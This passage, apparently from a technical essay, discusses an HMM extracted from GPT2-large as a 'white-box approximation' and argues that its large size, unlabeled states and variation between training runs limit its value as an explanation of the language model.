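Zhang, Kung and colleagues describe the HMM as a "white-box approximation" of the language model. The description is accurate in that one can compute quantities exactly from the HMM, such as the probability that a text contains a given word or ends within 20 tokens. But, as with any extracted automaton, these values are exact only for the HMM and may differ from the language model's.

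It is much harder to argue that the HMM explains the language model. The 32,768-state HMM for GPT2-large has about 2.7 billion parameters, three and a half times as many as the network it approximates. Its states have no labels, and a prefix generally leads to a distribution over many of them, so it may not correspond to any single state. A second training run from different starting weights may also produce an HMM with different states but a similar likelihood, so an explanation based on one run's states could reflect chance in the training.

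Someone could still try to interpret the states, and the compressed HMM would be a reasonable place to start because a person can read its lists of about 20 tokens per state. They would then have to check whether independent runs produce the same lists, and whether changing the prefix so that the HMM moves to another state changes the language model's predictions as the HMM predicts. The coach and employee example suggests that many differences that affect the language model's predictions would not show up in the states.
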